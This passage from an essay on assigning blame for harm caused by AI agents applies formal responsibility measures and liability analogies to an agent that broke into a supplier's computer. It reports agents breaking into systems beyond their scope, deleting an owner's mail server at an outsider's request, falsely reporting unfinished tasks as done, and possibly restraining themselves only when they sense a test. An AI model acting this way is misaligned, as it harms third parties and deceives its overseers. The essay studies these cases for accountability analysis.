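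This handles a case where the but-for test fails, since that test would count neither the prompt nor the harness as a cause. But the degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory, as a possible refinement. To calculate it, one adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each one completes the set needed for the harm. Of the six orders here, the model completes the set in four, and the prompt and the harness in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Of the $900,000 that the supplier could recover, the developer would owe $600,000 and the other two $150,000 each. The jury gave the harness company the largest share because the company had overruled the agent's attempt to stop, a fact the calculation doesn't include.

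### What each party knew

To account for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across all the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The same reasoning applies to a careless harness that runs on a thousand computers and does damage on only one.

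The table lists different beliefs for the three defendants, using invented figures. A "willing" model is one that would break in if something kept it going.

| Party | What it believed beforehand | Calculation | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | 1% chance that the model was willing, 10% chance that the harness would also push it | 0.01 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½) | 0.0095 |
| Harness company | 20% chance that the model was willing, 50% chance that the prompt would also push it | 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) | 0.15 |
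| Model developer | 30% chance that the model was willing, 80% chance that the prompt or harness would push it | 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.24 |

The harness company bears about 16 times as much blame as the owner, even though the prompt and the harness messages played the same causal role. Nearly all of that difference comes from what the company knew about the model.

A court may care more about what a party should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but high if the danger was well documented. By November 2026, after months of news about agents breaking into computers, a court might decide that a reasonable shop owner would have put the chance of a willing model at 10%. That would raise the owner's blame tenfold, to 0.095. If the court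 instead used what everyone knew after the break-in, the scores would return to 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the differences in what the parties knew beforehand would no longer count.

Averaging can also replace an all-or-nothing rule about causation. In another of their examples, a farmer's spraying raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbor catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, so the farmer would owe $100 for a cold that cost $300. If a limit in the shop owner's prompt would have prevented only 37.5% of break-ins, too few to meet the usual civil standard, the same rule would still make the owner pay 37.5% of the loss.

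Under this formula, though, the harness company could reduce its blame from 0.15 to 0.10 by persuading every customer to type "keep trying", because the harness would then never be the only thing pushing the agent. A company shouldn't become less blameworthy by encouraging its customers to be careless too. As Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, American tort law doesn't normally reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because another also caused the injury.

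### What the calculation leaves out

The measure doesn't account for duties. The agent couldn't have logged in without the supplier's default password, so the password scores 1, the same as the model's disposition and twice as much as the harness messages. Few people would accept that the supplier, who was the victim, was more responsible than the company that overrode the agent's request to stop. Chockler and Halpern say that moral judgments also depend on intentions and on the alternatives each party had, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

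It also can't distinguish between the parties when each was necessary for the harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents e-mail accounts and broad control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent deleted its owner's mail server to protect a secret, at the request of someone who wasn't its owner. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who let the agent run any command, or the company that trained the model. If each was necessary, all five score 1.

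A later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), offers a way to include duties. It ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and obeying the law counts as normal. When testing whether something was a cause, one may consider only situations at least as normal as what happened. A seat belt that breaks can count as a cause of a death if it fell below the legal standard. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the blame falls on the circumstances. A court could treat both a harness that overrides a refusal and a default password as abnormal in this sense, but it would still have to decide which lapse was worse. Halpern concedes that whoever builds the causal model has enough freedom in ranking situations to make any causal claim false.

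The scores also depend on how one divides the factors. Suppose the owner's lawyer shows that the harness kept the agent going in two ways, by sending messages and by restarting the session, and that either would have been enough. Two other changes are now needed before the prompt becomes decisive, so its score drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the prompt is the same. Halpern discusses a similar problem with two polluters who discharge 15 and 13 units when 14 are enough to injure someone. The smaller discharge counts as a cause if the larger polluter could have released any amount from 0 to 15, but not if it could only switch the flow on or off. He suggests listing the options the defendant really had. By that test, the two harness features should count separately only if the company could have turned one off without the other.

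Loops make this harder, because Halpern's method doesn't allow circular causes. An investigator would have to treat each of the agent's turns as a separate event, which leaves thousands of possible factors in a long run. The measure is therefore more useful for checking an argument about responsibility than for settling one. The survey *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, so it may also describe how juries think.

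### Proposals made for AI

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want agents to keep records from which investigators could calculate responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as

Pr(*harm*, given the run as it happened) − Pr(*harm*, given the same run without that party's decisions).

A party's share is proportional to this contribution if a reasonably informed person in its role should have foreseen the harm. The rest goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap. The results fill a "responsibility tensor", a three-dimensional table with a cell for each combination of party, harm and type of responsibility, such as legal or professional. Whoever governs the system decides how much each type counts.

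The formula fails on the shop owner's case. Removing either the prompt or the harness messages leaves the other in place, so both contributions are zero. Only the developer is left with a share, which Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids. The definitions also don't specify how much of the total should go to institutions.

The proposed records would be more useful to an investigator than the formula. Hu and colleagues built software that monitors a run and flags steps that often precede failure. In tests with an agent that browses the web, it flagged badly aimed searches about 25% of the way through the task and detours to an outside search engine at about 40%. They attribute the searches to the developer, who hadn't specified where the agent should look, and the detours to the platform operator, who hadn't blocked them. But the software only estimates the risk of failure, so a person still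 has to decide who should have prevented a risky step.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, focuses more on finding who must explain what happened than on dividing blame. It sorts the people behind an AI application into four layers and lists the records each should hold. The model's provider answers for the model's training and version, the application's developer for its guardrails and logs, the deploying organization and its professionals for human review, and the organization again for audits and compensation. In the supplier's case, an investigator following this scheme would ask the harness company for the log of the agent's request to stop and the reason for overriding it.

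Chaturvedi and colleagues say accountability most often breaks down between the application and the model provider, because a business can't give orders to the company that trained its model. They admit that their framework doesn't fit agents, because it assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. For agents, they would replace that review with advance permission for certain actions and a limit on the number of actions, and would require ways to interrupt the agent and undo what it did. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

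Three scholars at Harvard suggest borrowing from medieval English rules about animals. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort agents by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone controls and answers for them. In an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock gave an example of each type:

| Type | Responsible owner | Danger | Example |
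|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honor |
| Pit bull | Yes | High | AI used by the military |
| Fox | No | Low | An agent that spread false rumors about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | High | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The categories lead to practical rules. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital "collar" identifying its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Weinstock also likens an agent to a stray dog if it keeps running after its task has lapsed. The comparison describes a failed stopping rule well, and it implies that a person should have ended the run.

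The analogy is weaker when the owner is known but has lost control. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI had trained the agents, was running them and had identified them as its own within about a week. A pit bull that slips its leash still has an owner, who would benefit if a court treated it as a wolf. The framework also doesn't divide responsibility among several owners. The shop owner, the harness company and the developer each controlled the purchasing agent in a different way, so a judge would still have to compare what they did.

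Weinstock raises the possibility of giving agents with no owner a legal status like a corporation's, which would let them sue and be sued. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in an abstract published in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An agent with no such human behind it would still be out of the law's reach even with legal personality. *Law-Following AI* makes the related point that modern law protects animals by imposing duties on people.

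From the thirteenth century onward, courts across continental Europe tried dogs, pigs and horses as defendants, according to Legal History Miscellany (2018). Those trials look strange today, and trying an AI model would look just as strange unless the model could deserve blame. However, some philosophers think the alternative to blaming the model may be to blame nobody.

### The responsibility gap

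*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines which learn can cause harm for which no human is justly responsible. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is safe to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method but couldn't have known what the vehicle would learn on Mars. In Matthias's view, the programmer has become the "creator" of a software organism whose errors are an unavoidable part of learning.

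The argument fits today's agents in some ways. Nobody at any of the companies wrote the plan to use the administrator account, which appeared only during the run. Yao describes the same problem in tort law, where the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. But a language model usually stops learning before customers use it, so its developer can run the finished model thousands of times and measure how often it breaks in, which the Mars programmer couldn't do.

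Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors on a particular occasion. This sets the standard too high. Drunk drivers can't predict whom they will hit, if anyone, but people still blame them for taking the risk. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without adequate warnings. Much of the criticism of AI companies similarly concerns the decision to release or run a model, not each choice the model makes. Other critics add that people who let a machine act freely on their behalf accept responsibility for what it does.

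The gap also looks smaller when we separate blame from other kinds of responsibility. Matthias mostly treats them together, but a company that deserves no blame can still have a duty to explain what happened, pay the victim and prevent a repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to ascribe as systems become more complex. Some of that difficulty is only in reconstructing events, and good logs can help with that.

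A real gap remains when the harm is large and everyone's blame is small. If the developer and the harness company had tested the agent carefully and found a one-in-a-million chance of a break-in, it would be hard to blame anyone much for the supplier's $1 million loss. Other technologies also cause harm for which no one is much to blame, and Matthias observes that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes.

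### Whether a model meets the conditions for blame

Matthias holds that people are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. He draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who also require responsiveness to reasons. The process behind the act must let the person recognize good reasons, including moral ones, and sometimes act on them.

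Models seem to have some of the relevant knowledge. When researchers asked, Claude Mythos 5 often recognized that its attack would harm a real person. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that what it was doing was out of scope, and a person who had written that would find it hard to claim ignorance.

The argument against the model bearing any responsibility is that a correct answer to one question may not reflect stable understanding. Mythos 5's answers became less accurate as its attack went on, and many attacking runs contained no reasoning about harm. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably tell whom they served, who else might be affected or when a task was beyond them. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Those agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer models may do better, but agents of this kind still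 fall well short of an adult who knows what is going on.

One argument that a model has control over what it does is that an agent often has several actions available and different runs end differently. At least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face while hundreds of others took part. The argument against is that the model didn't choose its training, its goal or its harness, and the Claude model that tried eight times to quit couldn't end its own run. Humans don't choose their genes or upbringing either, so a lack of choice about training can't be enough to excuse a model. But a developer adjusts a model's dispositions directly and then makes thousands of copies, which parents don't do with a child. With that much control over what a model becomes, it is natural to trace the model's choices back to the developer.

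The strongest evidence against blaming Mythos 5 is that, in the replays, it responded far more to a direct order to leave the outsider alone than to the moral reason for the order. Some newer models hold back and give scope or harm as their reason, which is the best evidence that a model can respond to reasons in the way blame requires. But they may partly be reacting to signs that they are in a test. Their restraint is also odd evidence for blame, because it means the models that seem most capable of deserving blame didn't attack.

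Even a model that met all three conditions might not be a suitable target for blame. Matthias cites P. F. Strawson's idea that holding people responsible means treating them as suitable targets for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Resentment makes sense partly because its target can understand it, feel guilty and make amends. Nobody has shown that a model can feel guilt. The target of the resentment is also unclear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and each agent's run has ended. The trained model still exists, but so far as anyone knows it doesn't remember what those agents did.

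Current models therefore seem to have limited versions of knowledge and control, and to respond weakly and unevenly to moral reasons. That isn't enough to justify blaming them as people blame one another, though this could change as models improve. Shapira and colleagues reserve the word "responsibility" for humans and institutions, which is sensible for now. If a future model did deserve blame, its developer and operator wouldn't automatically deserve less, just as two people who commit a crime together can each be fully to blame for it.

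### Finding a fault without blaming the model

A developer can fix a model without deciding whether the model deserves blame. Mechanics call a brake faulty, and replace it, because it fails to stop the car. Similarly, a model has a faulty disposition if it breaks into strangers' computers more often than a reasonable alternative would. Researchers can test for this without knowing whether the model is conscious or understands what it is doing.

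The two judgments also need different amounts of evidence. Blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is unfair, so people rightly want to be fairly sure first. Retraining a model because of a mere suspicion may cost money and make the model less useful, but that can be worth it to prevent break-ins. Retraining changes the disposition directly, whether or not the model accepts that it did anything wrong, so it isn't much like punishment, even when a developer uses penalties to do it.

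A faulty disposition doesn't prove that the developer is blameworthy. In the worked example, the disposition scores 1 whether or not the developer knew about it, but the developer's blame rises from 0.24 to 0.8 if the developer was certain that the model was willing. An investigator who finds a faulty disposition should therefore ask what the developer's tests had shown, which warnings it ignored and whether it had a practical way to train the model differently. Calling the model reckless may usefully summarize its behavior, but it excuses the developer if the investigation stops there.
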